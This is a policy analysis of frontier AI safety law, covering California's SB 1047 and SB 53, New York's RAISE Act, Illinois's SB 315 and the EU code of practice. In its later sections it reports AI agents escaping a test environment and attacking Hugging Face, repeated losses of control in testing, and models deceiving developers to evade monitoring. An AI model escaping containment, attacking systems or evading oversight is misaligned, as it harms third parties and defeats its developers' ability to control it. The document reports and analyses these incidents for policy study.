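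### When a whole industry lags behind

When the probability of harm is so uncertain, a court will probably look at what other developers do. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat a failure to follow the industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. A risk of relying on industry practice is that the whole industry might be careless.

Judge Hand had dealt with that possibility fifteen years before the *Anna C* case. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three coal barges up the Atlantic coast to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow. The tugs had passed a safe harbour at the Delaware Breakwater around midnight, about two hours after a radio forecast of strengthening winds. Neither crew heard the forecast, because the only radios aboard belonged to the masters and did not work. Four other tows had already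 gone into the harbour, partly because of an earlier and milder forecast.

Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner could argue that it had done no worse than the rest of the trade. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) held the tugs liable anyway. He wrote that common practice is usually reasonable, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

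Lawyers quote that passage as authority that an entire industry can be negligent, but Hand didn't need to go that far. He pointed out that there was no custom about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not. His narrower holding was that when some firms have seen the need for a device, a court may say they were right and the others "too slack".

SB 1047's factors are consistent with both versions. A developer whose protocol was worse than its rivals' would have had to explain why, but matching them would not have automatically protected it from liability. Americans for Responsible Innovation charges that the leading developers have all retreated from their safety promises. The duty partly answers that charge, because a court can still find all the developers careless if they all drop the same precaution.

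Radios made the judge's job easy, however. They were cheap and fairly reliable, and anyone could see why a tug captain would want to hear the weather forecast. The four tows in the harbour even showed Hand what impartial experts had decided on the same day and in the same weather. A court comparing two developers' methods of blocking dangerous requests would have no evidence this clear. It might not even know what the methods were, because frontier developers' practices are often highly opaque, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out. Published protocols and audit reports would have helped, but the bill let developers redact trade secrets and anything that could endanger the public, and the details of a safeguard may well qualify on both grounds.

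### Objections to the duty

Critics find reasonable care too vague to guide a company. Their complaint has force because, where the legislature has set no definite standard, a California jury has to decide both what happened and "what the unformulated standard is of reasonable conduct". The phrase comes from a court opinion quoted in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se*, one of the state's model jury instructions. A developer deciding about the $30 million monitoring system would have to predict how a jury will view a probability that its own experts can't agree on.

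Supporters of the bill could reply that it gave developers more direction than ordinary negligence law does. It listed the factors for judging care, and the state would have issued guidance every year from 2027, with more specific suggestions for meeting each duty. Developers would have had to consider the guidance but could have chosen not to follow it. I think this is a good answer for precautions that are cheap or already common. For expensive and novel ones, the guidance could have been no better than the state's own estimate of the risk.

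Hindsight makes the uncertainty worse. Suppose a developer skipped the monitoring system because it honestly and reasonably estimated the risk at 1 in 10,000. Under Hand's formula, it was not negligent. But if the attack happens, jurors will find it hard to believe that it was ever so unlikely. SB 1047 would have offered some protection against this hindsight. Developers would have had to record their tests in enough detail for others to replicate them, so a court could have seen the evidence available at the time. The attorney general could also have brought cases before any disaster.

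Such records can also hurt the company that keeps them, since an opponent could use a worrying test result in court. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they learn. SB 1047 required testing and record-keeping, and counted a rigorous investigation as evidence of care. I think the best argument for combining a broad duty with prescribed practices is that the duty alone gives a developer some reason not to investigate risks.

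Another objection is that reasonable care presupposes accepted engineering practice, which frontier AI lacks. A bridge designer can be compared with other engineers who know how to keep bridges up. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges and juries may lack the expertise to assess a developer's precautions, and that the experts who could help them often have close ties to the companies. But a lack of consensus also makes detailed rules harder to write, so it is hardly a reason to prefer them. It is more likely to make the duty lenient, because a developer that chose any defensible method would have a good chance of winning. The duty would mostly catch developers that did no serious testing or ignored the results.

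The dispute over open-weight models was fiercer. A developer releases a model's weights when it publishes the numbers that the model learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that opponents thought the bill would devastate the open ecosystem on which small developers depend. In fact it did not ban open release. The shutdown requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled, and anyone who spent enough on fine-tuning became the responsible developer of the new model. (The drafting was muddled: read literally, the bill counted a lightly fine-tuned copy as a derivative of the original only if the fine-tuning had cost over $10 million.)

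Even so, the duty would have been harder to meet for open releases. A developer would have had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A company that runs its model on its own servers can fix weaknesses after release, but one that has published the weights can't get them back, so it needs to be more confident beforehand. The duty would require little beyond paperwork for a model that plainly can't help with a critical harm, and the law is meant to prevent the release of one that plainly can. The duty would discourage open release of models between these extremes, because a cautious lawyer would tell the developer to keep the weights private. A court could count the public benefits of openness as part of the burden of withholding a model, though a developer might not want to risk the company on that argument.

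In reply to all these objections, supporters argued that developers probably owe a duty of reasonable care already. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill cited the section of California's Civil Code that makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, likewise describes tort liability as always present in the background unless a law removes it. In 2026 Ramakrishnan concluded that ordinary negligence was the only kind of tort liability that clearly applied to AI developers. Courts have begun to hear such cases, mostly about chatbots and suicide. A federal court in Florida refused to dismiss one against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, but the company later agreed to settle, and a settlement does not clarify the standard of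 care.

If developers already owe this duty under the common law, they face its vagueness and the hindsight of juries even when a statute is vetoed. But the broad duty in SB 1047 then seems less important than either side supposed, as would the federal duty that senators discussed in 2026 if it only repeated the common law. SB 1047 would have changed more through its other provisions, which would have let the attorney general act before anyone was injured, made clear that developers must guard against misuse by others, and required them to test their models and keep the results.

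## Why do California, New York and Illinois hold developers to plans they write themselves?

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a much narrower bill by the same senator. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as it is called, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a plan for dealing with catastrophic risk, but leaves most of the plan's content to them. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the same model.

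### The idea of "trust but verify"

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers and policy experts what future legislation should contain, as Lawfare recounts. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), bases its principles on an ethos of "trust but verify". A month later, Senator Scott Wiener announced that SB 53 would put the group's recommendations into law (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, 2025).

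The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains the reasoning. If lawmakers act too soon, they may lock in policies that don't work, but if they wait, people may get hurt. Since the companies hold much of the technical expertise, SB 53 lets them design their own precautions and makes them disclose the evidence, which lawmakers can then use to write better laws. This is a good approach while the science is too immature for any amount of government spending to reveal the right rule, because the developers do the research at their own expense and the state learns from the results.

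The legislature also had a more practical reason, noting in SB 53's findings that the major developers already wrote and published such plans voluntarily, although not all of them reported enough. Companies are less likely to fight a law that makes their existing promises binding than one that requires commitments chosen by legislators.

The law does much less to "verify." The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and some confidential summaries, but SB 53 doesn't require any official to inspect a developer or check that it follows its plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance" and so depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

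Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step and think more should follow. They want California to become better able to evaluate models and to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They also point out that much depends on the state's early choices, such as how detailed the plans should be and which incident reports to look at first. One of them has since joined Anthropic and another now works at the Office of Emergency Services, so they aren't entirely detached observers.

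### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Most of the duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

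SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. As under SB 1047, help that consists of publicly available information doesn't count.

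The central duty is in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework that describes its approach to ten topics:

- how it uses national and international standards and the industry's best practices;
- how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests models against them;
- what safeguards it applies in response to the results;
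- how it reviews the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house;
- how it uses outside assessors;
- when it will update the framework;
- how it protects unreleased model weights;
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- how it makes sure that its staff carry all this out;
- how it manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

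California's SB 53 imposes an almost purely management-based duty. The legislature chose the topics a developer's plan must cover and left the developer to decide what the plan says about them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks.

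A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Smaller developers need only give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large ones must also summarise the risk assessments they made under their frameworks, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. No developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

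Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large.

SB 53 mentions due care only in its findings, which impose no obligations. There the legislature observed that collective safety will partly depend on developers taking care in proportion to foreseeable risks. The law's definition of catastrophic risk only settles which risks a framework has to address. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this standard as "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate", which the text doesn't support. Suppose a developer finds that its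 model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, publishes an accurate summary of the finding, and releases the model anyway. If its framework leaves release decisions to the chief executive's judgment, it may well have complied with SB 53 in full. Any duty to hold the model back would have to come from elsewhere, such as ordinary negligence law.

### What legislators took out

A late round of amendments made SB 53 less strict. The Assembly committee attributed the changes to "opposition concerns," while *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes them to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill, and several trade groups opposed it or asked for changes.

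| Provision | Before the amendments | In the law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Compulsory from 2030 | None |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Critical safety incidents | Some categories included incidents without actual harm | Those categories require actual harm |
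| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how SB 53's protection for whistleblowers became even narrower. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Engineers on other teams can still rely on California's general whistleblower statute if they report a breach of the law. That statute doesn't protect them if they report a danger that involves no breach, and under SB 53 a model can be very dangerous without its developer breaking the law.

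### Writing a weak plan, or weakening a strict one

A law that holds companies to their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. In the invented novice test, suppose one developer writes in its framework that it won't release a model if novices complete over 10% more laboratory tasks with its help than without. Its rival writes only that it will "take the results of biological testing into account". If each then releases a model that helps novices complete 12% more tasks, the first developer has broken the law, but the rival has complied as long as somebody looked at the results before the release.

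The stricter developer can also avoid breaching its limit by amending its framework. It could raise the limit from 10% to 15% on Monday and release the model on Tuesday. SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but no official has to approve either, and the statute sets no standard for the justification. "Our competitors have released similar models" would probably be enough. The public might not see the new limit until after the release, although the developer must publish a transparency report at release and could not claim in it to have kept to the old limit.

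A template by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows that a framework can comply with the law and still leave risks too high. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is meant to meet or exceed the requirements of both SB 53 and a stricter European code. It is far more detailed than California requires, with defined levels of risk and safeguards for each. Yet METR warns that it doesn't believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels". Some sections are only placeholders, so a real framework could be better, but SB 53 wouldn't require it to be.

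The best defence of the law is that even a weak plan is public. Customers, journalists and rival companies can compare it with other plans, and a court in a negligence case could ask why one developer promised so much less than the rest. A developer that loosens a limit must do so publicly and give a reason, which probably discourages the most blatant weakening of plans. Publicity does less to discourage vagueness, because a plan full of sensible-sounding generalities won't embarrass its developer until something goes wrong.

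SB 53 requires developers to plan and to carry out their plans, but it gives the government little means of checking that they do either. Coglianese and Lazer thought such checks essential where firms have no interest of their own in planning or following through.

### New York drops its ban, and Illinois adds an audit

New York's legislature originally wanted something closer to SB 1047. The RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", as the Carnegie Endowment reported at the time. This ban was closer to a duty of care than to strict liability, because it depended on whether the risk was reasonable at release and not on whether harm followed, though the Future of Privacy Forum classed it as strict liability. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report an incident, and would have faced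 fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. Under New York's practice of "chapter amendments", the governor signs the original bill and the legislature then makes the agreed changes in a separate one. According to a regulatory alert comparing the three states from KPMG, an accounting and advisory firm, the negotiators designed the changes to match many provisions of California's law. The amended act replaced the ban with a duty to write and follow a framework and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It kept the 72-hour deadline. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the remaining differences as minor but meaningful and the convergence as more important. New York also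 created an oversight office, which could house the expertise that California's law lacks.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which passed the state's House unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). It mostly mirrors California's law but adds an annual audit by an independent third party. New York's bill also had an audit clause until negotiators removed it, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

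| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | None | In the original act only | None |
| Independent audits | Dropped before passage | Dropped in negotiations | Annual, against the developer's own framework |

The Illinois audit only partly solves the problem. An auditor can catch a developer that breaks its own 10% limit, but has almost nothing to check if the developer has promised only to take results into account. Audits might even lead developers to write vaguer frameworks. Still, an auditor with access to internal records could establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, which outsiders usually can't.

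The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) raised a more practical objection, that nobody has the infrastructure to audit these frameworks credibly. The delay before the duty begins partly answers this objection. Illinois's audits start in January 2028, eighteen months after the governor signed the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California has begun to prepare auditors, though it does not require anyone to hire them. In 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

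MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three laws as the basis of a de facto national standard. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also supports them. In its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, and credits it with holding developers to their safety commitments.

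The statutes only partly support the second claim. For now, only California has such a duty in force, and it holds developers to their commitments only until they amend them. "Transparency" also understates a law that makes developers comply with their plans as well as publish them. The claim about pace is right for named tests and safeguards, which could soon be out of date, but it is weaker for audits and reporting deadlines. Illinois has prescribed an annual audit but no tests, and the audit requirement won't become obsolete when a more capable model appears.

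### OpenAI and the first year of SB 53

In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. In it, the company committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, it would place the model in one of three tiers and apply that tier's safeguards.

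The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI then broke the law at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the published reports on the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and given Astra that policy's highest rating for cyber risk. According to the Midas Project, the older policy doesn't assess loss of control.

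OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices aligned with regulatory requirements.

That reply raises a difficulty that SB 53's drafters may not have foreseen: a company can keep one document for the law and another for its actual decisions. If the Frontier Governance Framework is the binding plan, OpenAI had to carry out the assessments it describes and publish summaries of them. If OpenAI did the assessments but left them out of its reports, it probably broke the disclosure duty, unless it could justify redacting them. If it never did them, it broke its own framework. The older evaluations may overlap with these assessments enough to satisfy both duties, but that would be hard to argue for loss of control if the Midas Project is right. An outsider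 can't tell which of these happened, but an auditor of the kind Illinois will require could probably find out in a week.

A different gap emerged in July, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The state said that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the statute, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the statute defines such a risk by more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can also trigger a report without hurting anyone, but only if its behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk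 and doesn't arise in an evaluation meant to elicit it. On the most natural reading, a model could escape and do $900 million of damage without injuring anyone, and its developer would not have to report it.

This is a serious fault in a law meant to generate evidence. Lawmakers need to hear about near misses because they hope there will be few disasters to learn from. Pho reports that Wiener blamed the governor for preferring the narrower law to SB 1047. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, came to a similar view and asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

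Attorney General Rob Bonta had by then opened a formal investigation into the attack. His office subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and he sued in mid-November. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, that it lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and that it has admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports a further accusation that OpenAI obstructed the investigation.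 Johnson asked the company for comment and reported no reply.

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Both laws impose broad duties and long predate frontier AI. The first forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the second lets the state act against conduct that endangers the public. Bonta still has to prove the allegations, and a court may decide that a nuisance claim doesn't fit. But when a developer's models did attack another company, the attorney general relied on general duties about conduct and harm, which apply whatever the developer wrote in its plan and however few people were hurt.

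Two days after the lawsuit was first reported, Newsom proposed changing California's approach. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that "the state, not companies themselves" set baseline standards. Developers would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and would report more kinds of incidents. The state could order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required annual audits and a way to shut models down.

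Most of these recommendations would need new legislation. With a state baseline, a developer could no longer satisfy the law by promising almost nothing. But California would need to know what the baseline should require, and the state has had less than a year to learn from SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to give the legislature its first summary of reported incidents until January 2027, and the summary may not include the attack on Hugging Face.

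## How does the European Union turn a broad duty into specific measures?

Like California, the European Union has frontier developers write their own safety plans, but it also gives them a general duty to assess and reduce the risks, and a long code of practice that describes what a good plan contains. The duty comes from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it in July 2025.

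The duty covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, these are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to meet this test if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk.

### From one sentence to an appendix

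Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. Article 56 leaves the detail to codes of practice, which the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, helps to organise. The resulting code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, divides the four duties into ten commitments and the commitments into measures. An appendix sets detailed requirements for some of the measures.

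The table shows the duty to evaluate a model at each of these layers. The Act's wording is from RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*.

| Layer | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| Article 55 | Evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and document attempts to make it misbehave |
| Commitment 3 | Analyse every systemic risk it has identified, using evaluations as one of five elements |
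| Measure 3.2 | Run "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" that suit the model and the risk, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour |
| Appendix 3 | Make the results valid and reproducible, "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors", and give testers enough time, typically at least 20 business days |
| Glossary | Show validity by, for example, using large enough samples, keeping test questions out of the training data and repeating the tests under different conditions |

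Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Article 55 alone does not specify whether a multiple-choice biology quiz is enough. Measure 3.2's examples of methods include question sets, but also studies of how much a model helps people, like the invented novice test. Under Appendix 3, the quiz would be hard to defend on its own, because the results have to be informative about the model's behaviour outside the test. Testers also have to draw out as much of the model's ability as a relevant attacker could, so if a terrorist could plausibly retrain the model to stop refusing, the testers have to try that too.

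None of the layers sets the number of novices or a pass mark. The code becomes more exact about the quality of the evidence but leaves the choice of test to the developer. This is close to what Schuett and colleagues recommended in 2024, although they would have kept evaluation requirements abstract even in voluntary standards. The resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence, since Markus Anderljung, one of their co-authors, was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the code.

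Other duties become much more specific. The Act's requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay" becomes a deadline of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the developer learns of its model's involvement. Such incidents are reportable even if nobody is injured. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which California said fell below its reporting threshold, fits the EU's description of a serious breach much more easily.

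The security appendix is the most prescriptive part. For example, it calls for 256-bit encryption of model weights and a check at least every six months on who and what has access to them. But each technique is tied to an objective, and a developer may substitute another technique that achieves it. One objective is to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of the company, and the listed technique is a sandbox, an isolated environment for running it. OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained test environment in July, so a rule that only required a sandbox would have done little good.

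### Who decides which risks are acceptable

Every signatory must consider four systemic risks, in addition to any others it identifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. (OpenAI's Californian framework covers the same four.) For each risk, the signatory must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. A promise to "take the results of biological testing into account" might satisfy California's law, but it would not meet this requirement.

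The developer also has to explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin. In an invented example, a developer sets its highest tier for biological weapons at the point where novices complete 10% more laboratory tasks with the model's help. In its test, novices complete 8% more. But the testers suspect that they missed some of the model's ability, and earlier models gained about three points from better tools after release. With a three-point margin the figure is 11%, so the developer has to treat the tier as reached, apply the safeguards that its plan attaches to that tier, and then assess the risk again.

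A signatory commits to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. SB 53 contains no such condition. A signatory whose model could guide beginners through making a nerve agent would have to conclude that the risk was acceptable before releasing it, and defend that conclusion to the AI Office.

The developer still chooses the 10% figure. It could have chosen 30%, and the code doesn't specify what probability of mass casualties would be too high. But the developer has to justify its criteria and keep its whole plan at the state of the art, which the code defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology. A plan far looser than those of its competitors could therefore breach the commitment even if the developer followed the plan perfectly.

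This also makes it harder to loosen a limit just before a release. A developer that did so would have to record the change and the reason for it. The AI Office might not receive the revised plan until after the release, because the developer has five business days to send it. But the developer would also have to justify the new limit in a report on the model, which is normally due to the AI Office by the day of release.

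### What the AI Office receives

In its Model Report, the developer has to explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable developments would undermine that explanation. It also has to give the results of all the relevant evaluations and describe how it elicited the model's abilities. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs. An official can then see, for instance, that a model failed a task because it refused to try, which an average score would hide. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

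The developer can release the model on the day it sends the report, without waiting for approval. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter interim report and take up to 15 more business days to send the full one. It must then update the report whenever something materially undermines the report's reasoning. For its most capable models, it must generally also update the report every six months.

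The public sees much less than EU officials, who see the documents almost without redactions. Developers publish summaries of their plans and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive material. The EU relies mainly on its own officials to spot weak plans.

The developer's own tests aren't enough. Before release, it also has to have qualified evaluators from outside the company test the model, unless one of two exceptions applies:

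- The model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or that was on the market before the code came out. Among other conditions, it must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially add to the risk.
- The developer could not find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It then has to count their absence as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

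The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and proper information security. They must be financially independent of the developer and reach their conclusions free of its control. But the developer still picks them, and the second exception could tempt it to offer terms that no good evaluator would accept. It would have to explain the failed search in its Model Report, which would give the AI Office a chance to notice such terms.

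After release, the developer has to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies for the first exception. The developer must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Unlike the auditors in Illinois, these evaluators test the model itself, so they could find a danger missing from the developer's plan.

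### What a company gains by signing

The code is voluntary. Samwald and colleagues write that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so a signatory could follow every measure and still, in principle, breach Article 55. A signatory that misses a measure hasn't necessarily broken the law either, because the Commission enforces the Act and uses the code to judge compliance with the Act.

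A harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, has a stronger effect than an approved code. Under *Article 55*, a developer that meets such a standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. A developer that follows neither has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

Signing therefore mostly saves a company from inventing its own way to prove that it complies. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. The AI Office may still judge a company that refuses to sign by the code, so refusing may not give the company much freedom. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers before the office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects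 companies either to sign or to comply with the code's three chapters in another way.

Most of the large Western developers signed the code in the summer of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the scope of the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. It called the copyright provisions an overreach and considered other parts of the code harmful to innovation. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

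xAI's choice is some evidence against the idea that the safety measures were what companies found intolerable. It is only weak evidence, since a company can sign a chapter full of words like "appropriate" and argue later about what they mean.

### Too much detail, or too little

Critics who think the code prescribes too much can point to its forty pages and its demands for plans, reports, change logs and records, some of which developers must keep for ten years. The drafters respond mostly in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that give the reasons for the code. They want scrutiny and paperwork to be proportionate to the risk, with simpler routes for small companies. They concede that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge", and they want a developer's method recognised as an advance if the developer can show that it is at least as safe and more efficient.

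This is a good answer to the charge that the code dictates safety methods, since the code seldom does so outside the security appendix. It is less persuasive about the paperwork, which a developer has to produce whichever method it uses, and it hardly addresses Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty. The drafters want every measure interpreted in light of its purpose so that the code stays useful as models change, but this means a developer can't be sure that following the letter of a measure will be enough.

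The opposite criticism is that developers set their own level of acceptable risk. A company racing to release its model is a poor judge of how much danger the public should bear, yet the code lets it make the first decision. The code tries to address this by requiring the developer to justify its criteria, add a safety margin and follow the precautionary principle, especially where the data are too poor for a complete assessment. But the developer also chooses the margin, so a company that wants to release a model could set a high risk limit and a small margin, and write a well-worded justification for both.

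The AI Office can read a developer's justification, test the model itself and order changes, much as Schuett and colleagues wanted a regulator to do. The scheme therefore depends on the AI Office's ability to check what developers tell it. In November 2026 The Future Society and two other organisations, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding obligations still rest on developers' own declarations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and computation. They also want the code fully enforced, so they object more to how the EU supervises developers than to the measures themselves.

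### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A fine can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, 3% would be €600 million, far more than the $1 million California can seek for a violation of SB 53.

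The digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law, did not change that starting date. It postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for systems such as those used in hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety, but she didn't name the developers. The Commission asked how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. These questions closely follow the code. Officials separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

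By September the Commission was talking about harsher measures. Asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk adds that it asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

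These requests haven't yet led to a decision or fine against either company. In early December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

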